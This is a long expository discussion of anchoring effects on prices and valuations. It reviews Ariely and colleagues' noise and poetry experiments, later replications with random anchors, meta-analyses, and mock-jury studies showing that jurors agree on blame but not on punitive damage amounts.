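Students bid more for longer noises after either anchor, but the ratios between their bids depended on the anchor. The 60-second bid was 2.8 times the 10-second bid after the low anchor and 4.5 times after the high one. No single multiplier k can explain this, because the high anchor doubled the bids for 10 seconds and more than tripled the others. Adding a fixed sum would fit even worse, since the gap between the two conditions grows from 23 cents to $1.44.

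Students saw each other's bids, so the effective sample size behind these averages is closer to eight groups than to 53 people. A few very high bids may also have distorted the averages. In the 10-cent condition the average bid was 43 cents, but the average payment per noise was 8 cents. The payment was the fourth-lowest bid, which is the median in a group of seven, so a typical bid was probably far below the mean. In the first noise experiment, the researchers counted any price above $1 as $1.01, which limited the influence of extreme answers (they found the same results without this adjustment). The evidence on ratios is mixed, since they were stable in that experiment, which had more people and better control over outliers, but unstable in the auction.

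Bids within each group tended to converge, and their spread fell over the nine rounds in seven of the eight groups. But the groups converged on different prices, and the two anchor conditions showed no sign of approaching each other. The average payment per noise was 59 cents in the $1 condition, more than seven times as much as in the 10-cent condition. The bids that students saw on the board all came from people who had considered the same anchor. Someone who watched only one of these markets would have seen people settling on a common price, and might reasonably have taken it as a good estimate of how bad the noise was.

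### Three anchors in a row

Ariely and colleagues changed the anchor on every trial to test whether early answers carry over to later ones. Forty-four MIT students heard three 30-second noises that were about equally unpleasant: a steady high-pitched tone, a fluctuating one and white noise. Some students considered 10 cents before pricing the first noise, 50 cents before the second and 90 cents before the third. The others considered the same amounts in reverse order.

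| Order of anchors | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¢, 50¢, 90¢ | 33.5¢ | 43.5¢ | 45.3¢ |
| 90¢, 50¢, 10¢ | 72.8¢ | 63.2¢ | 63.1¢ |
| Gap | 39.3¢ | 19.7¢ | 17.8¢ |

On the third noise, the students who started at 90 cents still asked for 18 cents more than the other group, so the first anchor outweighed the latest one even though the noise had changed. If only the most recent anchor mattered, the two groups would have agreed on the second noise and swapped places on the third. If students had treated the three anchors as equally useful information, they would have agreed by the third noise, since both groups had then seen the same numbers. The 18-cent gap is the best support in the 2003 paper for the precedent account, in which people make later choices fit a first, partly arbitrary one. The first anchor's influence did weaken, however, and half of the gap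 between the groups was gone by the second noise.

We can't tell from the prices whether the students carried forward their first yes or no, the first price they named, or just a memory of the first number. Ariely and colleagues take the yes/no answers as further evidence that students acquired a stable price during the experiment. On the first trial, 55 percent said they would listen for 10 cents and 73 percent for 90 cents, a small difference for nine times the money. On the third trial, the figures were 41 and 82 percent. By then the students had other offers to compare with, so they could better judge whether an offer was low or high.

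The same answers also count against the precedent account. In the group whose last anchor was 10 cents, 41 percent said they would listen for that amount (9 out of 22, assuming equal groups). Anyone who would listen for 10 cents should then name a price of 10 cents or less, yet the group's average price was 63 cents. If all nine had done so, the other 13 would have needed to ask for about $1 each, the highest price the computer could draw. It is much more likely that some students agreed to 10 cents and then asked for more. The yes/no question was hypothetical, so a careless yes had no consequences. But if people can disregard a choice they have just made, a first choice can't be as binding as the account suggests.

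### How far an anchor reaches

A student whose digits led her to ask for $6 instead of $4 may have found the noise more unpleasant, or she may have put a higher price on the same unpleasantness. In the first case, the anchor should also affect comparisons that don't involve money. To check, Ariely and colleagues had the 90 students in the Social Security experiment rank 11 annoyances, including missing a bus by a few seconds, buying spoiled milk and running out of toothpaste at night. On average, 300 seconds of the noise ranked second, behind the missed bus. Neither the students' digits nor the order of the durations had a detectable effect on its rank. The correlation between anchor and rank was −0.096.

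With 90 students, this result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.11, so the anchor may have had a modest effect on the ranking. The effect was probably weaker than the one on prices, where the difference between high and low digits amounts to a correlation of about 0.5. One of the annoyances was paying a fine for a late video. Since the fine was a sum of money, a student who consistently applied a higher price to the noise should have ranked the noise further above the fine.

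The other test came at the end of the experiment with three anchors. The experimenter closed a vise on the student's finger until it started to hurt, then tightened it another quarter-turn. The student chose between 30 seconds of this and 30 seconds of the first noise. In the group that had started at 10 cents, 72 percent chose the noise, compared with 64 percent in the group that had started at 90 cents. The difference is not significant, but each group had only about 22 students, so the true difference could be as large as 36 percentage points in this direction or 18 in the other. A low first anchor could well have made the noise seem milder, so this null result is much weaker evidence than the one on rankings.

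To test whether anchors have such large effects only on an abstract scale like money, Experiment 6 left money out. Its 59 participants, at Berkeley, heard the noise and tasted a mixture of equal parts Gatorade and vinegar. Half said whether they would rather drink 2 ounces of the mixture or hear the noise for one minute, and the other half considered three minutes. They then chose repeatedly between drinking 1, 2 or 4 ounces and hearing the noise for between 10 seconds and eight minutes. The experimenter would pick one of these choices at random and carry it out. People who had considered one minute would endure up to 82 seconds of noise, on average, to avoid the drink, while those who had considered three minutes would endure up to 162 seconds. People also accepted more noise to avoid larger drinks.

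An anchor can therefore change how people trade one unpleasant experience for another. This seems to conflict with the ranking result, but the opening questions were different. Here, both the opening question and the later choices compared the noise with the drink. Students who ranked the annoyances had first answered a question about noise and money, and then compared the noise with buses and milk. These results led Ariely and colleagues to suspect that precedents are narrow, with an anchor influencing only the kind of exchange that the opening question was about.

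The classroom experiment left open whether a higher price reflects a higher opinion of the item. The ranking result suggests that the anchor mainly affected how students turned their opinion into an amount, and had less effect on the opinion itself. The vinegar experiment shows that the amount can be in seconds as well as dollars. But a single ranking task is weak evidence for such a general claim.

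### Paying to hear poetry, or wanting payment

The noise was unpleasant in all of these experiments, and the anchors affected only how much money or vinegar it took to make up for it. In three more studies, Ariely and colleagues tested whether an opening question could also influence whether people treat an experience as good or bad. They named the idea after Tom Sawyer, who gets his friends to pay him for the chance to whitewash his aunt's fence.

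In the first study, 146 Berkeley undergraduates learned that Ariely, their professor, would read from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* for 15 minutes the following week. About half were asked whether they would hypothetically pay $2 to attend, and 3 percent said yes. The others were asked whether they would attend if paid $2, and 59 percent said yes. The researchers then told everyone that the reading would be free and asked who wanted an email with the time and place. Of the students first asked about paying, 35 percent wanted the email, compared with 8 percent of those first asked about being paid.

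The second study, in a large MIT class, also varied the quantity being priced. One group of 91 students considered paying $10 for ten minutes of poetry, and another group of 73 considered accepting $10 to listen. Both groups then gave their prices for one, three and six minutes. On average, the first group offered money and the second group wanted it, and both named larger sums for longer readings. The groups then swapped questions and priced a different activity, participation in a decision-making study, with the same pattern of results. The wording may have contributed to these results, because the researchers asked the second group for the minimum they would accept, and a student who would have enjoyed the poetry had no obvious way to say so.

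The third study was better designed. Ariely first read aloud for about a minute, so that students had less reason to treat the question as a hint about the quality of the reading. Both versions of the question appeared on the same page, and the last digit of each student's Social Security number determined which one she answered. A student with a 7 said whether she would attend if paid $7, and a student with a 6 said whether she would pay $6 to attend. All the students then considered the same list of 21 offers, from receiving $10 to paying $10.

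| Opening question | Would attend for free, first study | Would attend for free, third study | Average value of the reading, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you pay to attend? | 35% | 49% | −$1.13 |
| Would you attend for payment? | 8% | 9% | −$4.46 |

The third study largely rules out that explanation, because it is hard to see how a student could infer anything about the poetry from whether her own digit was odd or even. However, the effect was smaller than the comparison with Tom Sawyer suggests. On average, both groups put a negative value on the reading, and half of those who had considered paying would not have gone even for free. The question seems to have changed the decision of roughly four students in ten, who were presumably close to indifferent. Ariely and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately chose a somewhat ambiguous experience and that some experiences are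 plainly good or bad.

The size of the digit made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for whether it was odd or even. Students who considered paying $8 valued the reading no more than those who considered paying $2. The noise experiments had found a strong effect of the amount. A weak effect could have gone undetected here, with 81 students and digits from 0 to 9. Ariely and colleagues conclude that the question mainly determined whether the reading seemed positive or negative, not how positive or negative.

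The link between duration and money in the second study is the orderly part of these results, but the order is limited. The longer reading is the better option for a student who would pay more for six minutes than for one, and the worse option for a student who wants more money to sit through six minutes than through one. The two groups therefore ranked the same readings in opposite orders, at least on average and in their hypothetical answers. The formula v(x) = k · f(x) can fit both groups only if k changes from positive to negative, and the groups don't meet even "same order", the least demanding grade of shared structure. They do share a rule that more minutes call for more money, whoever is paying, but a student could follow that rule without having any opinion of Whitman.

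## Repeating the experiment with openly random numbers

Participants in the 2003 experiments could have suspected that their anchors meant something. An amount on the screen might have been a hint, and a Social Security number at least belongs to the person who writes it down. An openly random anchor, such as a roll of dice, leaves less room for this suspicion. Two research teams have tried such anchors on goods that people could actually buy or sell, and neither found much effect. Other teams found clear effects with numbers from a deck of cards or a computer, so part of the disagreement is about what participants believed those numbers were.

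### Numbers from a spreadsheet

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran four experiments in a laboratory at UCLA. Each participant pressed a key to generate a number from 0 to 99 in Excel and copied it next to six items. She said whether she would sell (or buy) each item for that many dollars, then stated her lowest selling price or highest buying price. The researchers used the BDM procedure to settle the outcome for a few randomly chosen participants.

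| Experiment | People analyzed | Correlation between number and price | Highest fifth ÷ lowest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling goods (WTA) | 79 | −0.11 to 0.21 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Buying goods (WTP) | 78 | −0.08 to −0.01 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Selling goods, BDM not explained | 79 | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Selling lotteries | 108 | −0.08 to 0.08 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 2003 classroom, for comparison (WTP) | 55 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 2.2 to 3.5 |

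In the first experiment, the random number correlated significantly with the asking price only for the financial calculator. Sellers whose numbers were in the highest fifth asked for more than those in the lowest fifth for all six goods, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as a sign that anchoring is real but small. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the same people priced all six goods, so a few demanding sellers who happened to draw high numbers could have raised the ratio between the two groups' prices for every good.

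The buying experiment most closely resembles the 2003 classroom experiment, and it shows no anchoring. For five of the six goods, people with the highest numbers offered less than people with the lowest. The manuscript's table repeats two correlations from the first experiment exactly, probably because of a copying error. After the researchers dropped 11 people with questionable answers, all six correlations lay between −0.07 and −0.02. With 78 people, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect on any one good, but not an effect as strong as the one on the 2003 keyboard bids.

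Fudenberg and colleagues changed much more than the source of the anchor. Their participants were mostly undergraduates from a laboratory mailing list, not MBA students in class. They replaced the two wines and the trackball with a planner, a financial calculator and a cordless mouse, because they couldn't offer wine to people under 21 and few students in 2009 knew what a trackball was. The three potential buyers in the WTP experiment each received $93, enough to cover any purchase, whereas the MBA students had spent their own money. The team avoided Social Security numbers because some people in a pilot worried about privacy. The explanation of the BDM procedure was another difference, so the third experiment tested its effect by leaving it out, and the results hardly changed.

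The lotteries were simple, such as a 50 percent chance of $100. Chapman and Johnson had found clear anchoring on a lottery with more awkward odds and prizes. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that anchoring disappears when people are familiar with the item they are pricing, but most students surely know chocolate better than lotteries. A likelier reason is that half of $100 is easy to work out, and the median price for that ticket was exactly $50. The instructions also advised participants to start at $100 and work down in steps of $5, which gave everyone the same starting point besides the anchor.

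The numbers in the lottery experiment may not have been fully random either. The yes/no answer could count for real money, so sellers stood to gain from a high number, and one participant complained that others were pressing the key repeatedly to get a better one. Of the 108 participants, 34 had numbers in the highest fifth of the range, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Fudenberg and colleagues repeated the analysis without the suspicious cases and again found no effect.

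### Wine and ten-sided dice

Participants at UCLA had to trust that the spreadsheet's numbers were random. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had participants generate the numbers themselves. At the University of Amsterdam, an experimenter brought a ten-sided die to each of 316 participants, who rolled it twice to produce a price. A six and then a four gave a price of €6.40. Each participant said whether she would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then named her lowest selling price under the BDM procedure. The bottles had cost €6 or €7.50. To keep other numbers from acting as anchors, the researchers gave no worked example and did not reveal the highest price the procedure could draw.

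They registered the design and main tests in advance. People with above-median rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the others for €5.79, a ratio of 1.05. Each extra euro on the dice was associated with a price about 2 cents higher (a slope of 0.019), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10 cents lower to 14 cents higher. Dropping the 51 people whose price contradicted their own yes-or-no answer made no difference.

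Ioannidis and colleagues put their statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, at 99 percent. Their sample sizes imply that this figure assumes a gap of nearly half a standard deviation between people with high and low rolls. For a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, the power would have been only about 40 percent. For this bottle of wine, the study therefore rules out an effect close in size to those found in 2003, but not a small one.

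The anchors were not too extreme to matter either, since they ranged from €0 to €9.90 and the average price was about €6. The next part of the experiment suggests that participants did not simply know what the wine was worth to them. They traded the wine in markets of two or eight people and then priced it again. Their prices differed from their group's average by €2.06 before trading and by €1.64 afterward. People who had ignored the dice moved toward the prices of other traders. Some of this may be conformity, but other people's offers, unlike dice, are also evidence of what a bottle is worth.

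### Studies that found an effect

In *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability* (2010), Oscar Bergman and colleagues repeated the classroom procedure with 116 undergraduates in Sweden. As in 2003, the anchors were digits from identity numbers and the goods included two wines. The effect was significant for five of the six goods. Participants with above-median digits gave prices 43 percent higher than the rest, compared with 71 percent in the original, according to figures that Ioannidis and colleagues compiled.

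The noise experiment replicated less well. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated it with 116 people in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014). The high-anchor group asked for 29 percent more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50 percent more in 2003, and the 2014 gap was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with either a moderate effect or no effect.

Yoon and colleagues tried to find out why the replications disagreed. In their first experiment, 116 undergraduates priced goods such as a Bluetooth keyboard, a box of chocolates, and vouchers for a normal and a fancy dinner. Some used digits of their Social Security number as the anchor, and others drew a card from a deck numbered 0 to 99. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised the average WTP by 19 cents. The increase was about 21 cents for the cards and 18 cents for the digits. But only 68 people used cards and 48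 used digits, so the effect of the cards could plausibly be anywhere from 18 cents larger to 11 cents smaller than the effect of the digits.

Students in a marketing class and students from a laboratory pool also responded similarly. In a second experiment, with 82 students, introducing the task as a class exercise or as research made no detectable difference. In an experiment with another 216 students, each student drew a new card for each product, and the effect was 26 cents per dollar. Each product had its own deck, with prices the researchers had chosen to suit it, so a suspicious student could have taken the number on the card as a hint.

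Yoon and colleagues found one partial explanation for the UCLA results. Numbers from 0 to 99 cover most of what people might pay for a keyboard, but most of them are too high for cheap goods. In their own first experiment, 67 percent of bids for the keyboard fell between $25 and $75, compared with only 8 percent of bids for the chocolates. Anchors had more influence on goods with a larger share of bids in that range, and the UCLA goods had the smallest share on average. But this cannot explain the null result with dice, or why the UCLA students showed no anchoring on their keyboard, since their average bid of $31.50 was well within the range of the anchors.

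Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, tested whether anchoring distorts only the immediate answer or persists once the number is out of mind. In one experiment, 150 students considered buying six products at a random price and stated their WTP for each, then did so again four or eight weeks later. Each extra dollar in the random price raised WTP by 24 cents in the first session and still raised it by 12 cents in the last, although only 41 students correctly recalled their number.

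The next experiment, with 628 people online, bears on the precedent account, in which people keep later choices consistent with a first one. Half of the participants answered only the yes/no questions in the first session and first named prices a week later. By then the effect was about 12 cents per dollar whether or not people had stated a price at the start, so it doesn't require a desire to match an earlier price. People could still have been trying to match their earlier yes or no, but those whose prices contradicted that answer showed more anchoring. Yoon and Fong suggest that these people were less sure of their values. They conclude that the anchor shapes the valuation itself, which people later retrieve. This conclusion keeps the 2003 paper's idea of imprinting but drops the idea that people are trying to be consistent.

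### Sorting the studies by type of anchor

Ioannidis and colleagues also reviewed 19 studies with real incentives, selected from the 1,493 papers citing the 2003 article, and sorted the anchors into three classes. An informative anchor is one that a reasonable person might take as guidance, such as a suggested donation. An uninformative anchor comes from a random procedure that the researchers fully explained to participants. A questionable anchor is one that the researchers meant to be meaningless but that participants may have thought meaningful.

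| Study | Source of the anchor | Class | Average price, high ÷ low anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, classroom | Social Security digits | questionable | 1.71 |
| Bergman and colleagues | identity number digits | questionable | 1.43 |
| Yoon and Fong | cards or computer | questionable | 1.33 |
| Yoon and colleagues | mostly cards | questionable | 1.30 |
| Maniadis, Tufano and List | amounts set by the experimenters | informative | 1.29 |
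| Ioannidis and colleagues | dice | uninformative | 1.05 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling goods | Excel | uninformative | 1.00 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying goods | Excel | uninformative | 0.99 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, lotteries | Excel | uninformative | 0.96 |

Uninformative anchors had close to no effect on average, while the other two classes together had a sizable effect, and the difference was highly significant. But the uninformative class contains only two papers, the one from UCLA and the reviewers' own.

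Social Security numbers are in the questionable class mainly because about a third of the participants in Chapman and Johnson's lottery experiment said the number was informative. Fudenberg and colleagues add that 57 percent of the participants in another of Chapman and Johnson's experiments thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them. They also note that the digits are correlated with where and when a person was born, though they doubt that this affects bids. The argument is only that some students may have thought their digits were informative about the chocolates, even though none of this gives them a good reason to think so.

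The coding of the card experiments matters more, and it is debatable. Yoon and Fong told people that the price "will be determined randomly" by the number on the card they received. Ioannidis and colleagues object that this does not exclude a link between the card and the true price. They are right, but their standard is strict, since a person told that a price is random would normally assume that it has nothing to do with the product. Moving the two sets of experiments by Yoon, Fong and Dimoka to the uninformative class would raise the average effect in that class, weighted by sample size, from almost nothing to about 0.4 standard deviations. The review's main result therefore depends heavily on how one interprets this instruction.

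Two other features of the review make its averages hard to interpret. Questionable anchors had a stronger effect than informative ones, which is odd if anchors work by conveying information. Ioannidis and colleagues infer that many participants must have thought the questionable anchors informative. But a single paper on pay-what-you-want pricing, with more than 19,000 participants and a small effect, carries 85 percent of the weight in the informative class. The review also counts the third poetry study as anchoring on a questionable number, with a ratio of 3.95, but that ratio compares students who considered being paid with students who considered paying, not high digits with low ones.

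### Averages across the literature

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of willingness to pay and willingness to accept from 24 articles, including many with hypothetical prices. The average correlation between anchor and price was 0.27, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.34. Yoon and colleagues had found the same average in a much smaller set of experiments. At that correlation, the anchor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in prices, compared with 10 to 27 percent in the 2003 classroom experiment.

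The average correlation was 0.21 for random anchors (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.27), 0.28 for fixed anchors that came without an explanation, and 0.42 for anchors with some relevance to the good. This review and the one by Ioannidis and colleagues seem to disagree about random anchors because they classify Social Security numbers differently. Li and colleagues count them as explicitly random and find a clear effect of random anchors, whereas Ioannidis and colleagues treat them as anchors that appear to carry information. In both reviews, anchors work better when they seem relevant.

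*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 effect sizes from numerical judgments of all kinds. In the 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors, the average gap was 0.83 standard deviations. The correlation of 0.27 for prices converts to a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations, so anchors seem to move prices less than they move judgments in general, though still by a fair amount.

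| | Li and colleagues | *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | WTP and WTA | numerical judgments in general |
| Average effect | correlation of 0.27 | 0.83 standard deviations |
| Random numbers | weaker effect (0.21) | reduced or no effect |
| Incentives | no discernible effect after controls | reduced or no effect with incentives |
| Publication bias | probably not a major problem | extensive, but the effect stays large after correction |

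The disagreement about incentives probably arises from comparing studies that also differ in other ways. In Li and colleagues' data, the average correlation was 0.31 in studies with no incentives and 0.16 in studies where every participant faced real consequences. This difference disappeared once they controlled for other differences between the studies, such as the type of anchor. Randomly assigning incentives within an experiment avoids this problem. The preprint of the larger meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, included such an experiment with 1,968 people, and incentives did not change the strength of anchoring.

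Li and colleagues are more tentative about publication bias than the table suggests. Their plot of effect sizes is lopsided, as it would be if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but a formal test for this was not significant. Even if no studies were missing, an average correlation such as 0.27 would not reliably predict the result of a new experiment, because the studies differ far more than chance would allow. Real differences between studies account for about 88 percent of the variation in the results of Li and colleagues, and 94 percent in the larger meta-analysis.

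### Mistaken for information?

Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that anchored prices come from people "being too gullible when they process information". If so, the students in the 2003 classroom might have had fairly definite preferences and still bid more for the keyboard because they half-believed that their digits gave some information about it. Their bids would then reflect a mistake about the evidence, and would not support Ariely and colleagues' conclusion that the students lacked values of their own.

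The 2003 paper had already answered a similar objection with an experiment that used three anchors in a row. The first anchor still had the most influence on the last price. It would not have had this extra influence if people had treated the anchors only as information.

This is a good reply to the claim that participants were weighing information sensibly, but a weaker one to the claim that they were gullible. A student might take 90 cents as a hint, settle on a price, and then mostly ignore later amounts that conflict with it. The first amount would then influence the price because it seemed informative, and the influence would last because the student followed the earlier price. The experimenters had also chosen the amounts themselves, so Ioannidis and colleagues would class them as informative. The result shows that an early hint can outlast later ones, but not that an early random number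 would.

Yoon and Fong's results on persistence don't settle the matter either. A person who took the number on a card as a hint that a humidifier was worth a lot could easily remember the humidifier as valuable and forget the card.

More direct evidence on whether anchoring requires information is mixed. In one of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, the third of participants who called the number informative were less affected by it than the rest, the opposite of what the gullibility explanation predicts. In another, Yoon and colleagues note, the 15 percent who called it informative were more affected. Participants gave these reports afterwards, so the reports may not reflect what they thought while pricing. Experiments that vary the anchor itself are more convincing. Yoon and colleagues cite one in which numbers from receipts in people's own wallets had less effect on answers to factual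 questions than numbers built into the questions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the right answer.

These results suggest that apparent information strengthens anchoring, but not that anchoring requires it. They also mostly concern judgments other than prices people might have to pay. Of the pricing studies, the UCLA one changed the participants, the goods and the source of money as well as the anchor, so it can't isolate the effect of the random numbers. The Amsterdam study used a plainly random anchor but had no group with a Social Security number or a suggested price for comparison. It shows that dice didn't change the price of one kind of good, but the explanation for this is inferred from other people's experiments. Yoon and colleagues made the right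 comparison within a single experiment, but with few people and cards whose randomness the critics dispute. A better test would randomly assign several hundred people to dice, identity numbers or a suggested price, and have them all price the same goods.

Until someone runs that experiment, the gullibility explanation seems plausible but unproven. It fits the dice and spreadsheet results but doesn't easily fit the card results. It also doesn't explain why several studies in the informative class, including the repeat of the noise experiment, found so little effect.

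### Structure in the replications

Almost all of this work concerns the level of prices, and the replications rarely tested directly whether the structure stayed orderly. Several could not have tested it. The Amsterdam participants, for example, priced only one bottle of wine, so there was no other price to compare. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated an experiment that had varied the length of the noise, but the reviews report only the effect on the level of prices.

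Yoon and colleagues report group averages that allow a check. They used two dinner vouchers in place of the two wines in the original classroom experiment.

| Anchor in the first experiment | Normal dinner | Fancy dinner | Fancy ÷ normal | Keyboard ÷ mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $20.06 | $27.62 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Second fifth | $28.04 | $42.27 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Middle fifth | $30.87 | $43.13 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
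| Fourth fifth | $36.74 | $51.87 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Highest fifth | $35.52 | $51.35 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

From the lowest fifth to the highest, the price of the fancy dinner rose by 86 percent and that of the normal one by 77 percent, so the ratio between them hardly changed. This is the 2003 pattern on a smaller scale. In the second experiment, the ratio between the dinner prices varied more, from 1.2 to 1.7, but each group of about 16 people still valued the fancy dinner above the normal one. As in the original, these are group averages, and any student could see which dinner was supposed to be better.

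The same data give less support to the formula v(x) = k · f(x), in which an anchor multiplies every price by the same factor. In the first experiment, the six average prices in the highest fifth total 1.58 times those in the lowest. Multiplying each of the lowest group's prices by 1.58 predicts the highest group's prices with an average error of about $4.80. Adding $12.41 to each price predicts them equally well. In the 2003 data, multiplication predicted prices modestly better than addition.

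The UCLA buyers' prices were orderly too. In every fifth of the group, the keyboard drew the highest average bid and the mouse the second highest, and the cheaper goods changed places only twice. The random numbers had not moved the overall level of their bids, so this order is what one would expect from people with ordinary, fairly stable preferences. Someone who saw only how a group's prices related to each other could not tell whether an anchor had shifted them all.

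## Jurors who agree on blame and disagree on dollars

Levels can differ widely even when no experimenter has supplied an anchor. In two identical cases against BMW in Alabama, argued before the same judge, one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. Punitive damages are money that the losing side pays on top of compensation, as a punishment and a warning. The example comes from *Punitive Damages* (2002), a book by Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and colleagues about experiments with mock juries. The two juries may have disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved, or they may have felt much the same about it but had no shared sense of how to turn that feeling into dollars.

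Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, separated these possibilities by asking some people about blame and others about money.

### One set of injuries, three questions

The researchers recruited 899 adults who were eligible for jury service. They wrote 28 short cases in which a product had injured someone and the manufacturer already owed compensation. Each person read 10 of the cases and answered the same question about each. Some rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and others rated how severely it should be punished, both on seven-point scales. The rest named an amount of punitive damages in dollars, with no upper limit. About 107 people answered each question about each case.

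| | Outrage | Punishment | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation due to the case | 29% | 49% | 6% |
| Same share, after ranking each person's answers | 42% | 58% | 51% |
| Correlation between two juries of 12 | about 0.83 | about 0.92 | 0.42 |

The percentages come from a later paper on the same data, *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999). The first row is also roughly the expected correlation between two randomly chosen people who judge the same cases. For dollars, that correlation is close to zero, at about 0.06. The other 94 percent of the variation in dollar amounts comes from differences in how harsh or lenient people generally were, and from noise.

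For the last row, the researchers simulated juries by pooling the answers of 12 people at a time. The dollar awards of two such juries had an average rank correlation of 0.42 across the cases. The figures for outrage and punishment are estimates from the first row. If a share p of the variation in single answers is due to the case, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at about np/(1 + (n − 1)p). The formula gives 0.43 for dollars, close to the simulated result, so it should also be fairly accurate for outrage and punishment.

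The agreement on blame is therefore mostly between groups rather than individuals. Two individuals would agree only moderately about how severely to punish a company, but pooling 12 opinions cancels most of their differences. When the answers are in dollars, pooling 12 doesn't cancel enough of the differences for juries to agree. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, also estimated what juries made up entirely of men, women, rich people, poor people or members of one ethnic group would decide, and found that these juries would rank the cases similarly. *Outrage heuristic*, a later retrospective on the project, adds that ratings from a group of only six people could predict those of another group.

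The simulated jurors never spoke to each other. The later experiments used more than 600 mock juries, and Feigenson, who reviewed the book in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reports that deliberation increased both the size and the variability of awards.

### Scaling without a modulus

Kahneman and his coauthors draw their explanation from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In one common procedure, an experimenter plays a series of tones and asks listeners to give each a number in proportion to its loudness, so that a tone that seems twice as loud gets twice the number. Usually the experimenter first assigns a number, say 100, to a reference tone. Psychophysicists call this number the modulus.

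Without a modulus, listeners have to choose their own starting point, so their numbers differ greatly while the ratios stay fairly stable. Except in unusual cases such as deafness, a listener who gives low numbers has started lower, and there is little reason to think she hears less.

Jurors who set punitive damages are in the same position. The dollar scale has a meaningful zero but no ceiling, and nobody tells them what award a standard case of misconduct deserves. Suppose two jurors consider three companies, and both think the second behaved twice as badly as the first and the third six times as badly as the first.

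| Case | Badness, according to both | Juror A | Juror B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Second | 2 | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Third | 6 | $600,000 | $30 million |

In the formula v(x) = k · f(x), the jurors share f, but k is $100,000 for Juror A and $5 million for Juror B. Their awards have the same ratios between companies, yet Juror B would make the least blameworthy company pay more than eight times what Juror A would make the most blameworthy one pay. Averaging the two awards wouldn't help much, because 98 percent of each average would come from Juror B.

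Two transformations of the real answers test whether something like this happened. Taking logarithms turns a constant multiplier into a constant difference and reduces the weight of enormous awards. This raised the share of variation due to the case from 6 to 42 percent. Ranking each person's awards removes the multiplier and raised the share to 51 percent, about as high as for the two rating scales. The dollar answers therefore contained much the same information about the cases as the ratings did, even though their level varied greatly from person to person.

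Unlike A and B, the real jurors differed in more than their multipliers. If that had been the only difference, ranking would have brought the share close to 100 percent. Part of the shortfall arises because people read different sets of ten cases, but much of it must come from disagreement about which companies deserved more punishment. The data support a shared ranking among groups but only a loosely shared one among individuals.

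Exxon Corporation paid for the study, as Sunstein and colleagues disclose, and large companies have an interest in evidence that punitive awards are arbitrary. A similar result from Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues is therefore useful, because they studied awards by real juries and thought critics had overstated their unpredictability. They found that the logarithm of an award was fairly predictable from objective features of the case. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding, but reply that the parties "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". An error that looks modest on a logarithmic scale may be the difference between $1 million and $10 million.

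One of their proposed reforms amounts to giving jurors a modulus. Jurors would rank the case among a set of standard ones, or rate it on a scale with a top and a bottom, and a formula or a judge would convert the answer into dollars. This would make awards more predictable, but it would not establish the correct amount, because someone would still have to decide what the standard cases are worth.

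### Dollars as an expression of attitude

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade extend this explanation to surveys that ask what people would pay for public goods, such as protecting a species. They argue that the answers express attitudes rather than economic preferences. They use "attitude" as social psychologists do, to mean a favorable or unfavorable evaluation of something, with a certain strength. This is narrower than the sense used earlier, which also includes beliefs and preferences. On their view, a juror's outrage and a survey respondent's concern for whooping cranes are real, but the translation of either into money is largely arbitrary.

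They describe each response as the sum of three parts: a shared feeling about the object, something specific to the question, and error. If the shared part dominates, different questions should rank the same objects similarly, and they did. The median awards ranked the 28 injury cases much as the average punishment ratings did (a correlation of 0.92). The match with the outrage ratings was somewhat weaker (0.80). In another study, with 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum, average offers of money for 37 public causes had rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with ratings of importance, political support and expected satisfaction from giving.

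The classroom experiment with wine and keyboards could compare prices only with other prices. Here the order of the dollar answers matches one that other people produced without using dollars. Some of the match may still come from the descriptions, as with the wine scores. A juror could recognize, without being very outraged, that a company had behaved worse by ignoring a known danger.

These correlations also compare group averages, and no juror gave both an outrage rating and an award. John Payne and colleagues provide better evidence about individuals. They asked 190 citizens about five environmental issues in two sessions, two weeks apart. The median correlation between a person's money offers and their ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.69 between two kinds of rating. So individuals' offers tend to follow their own ratings, although a correlation across five issues is a rough measure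 for any one person.

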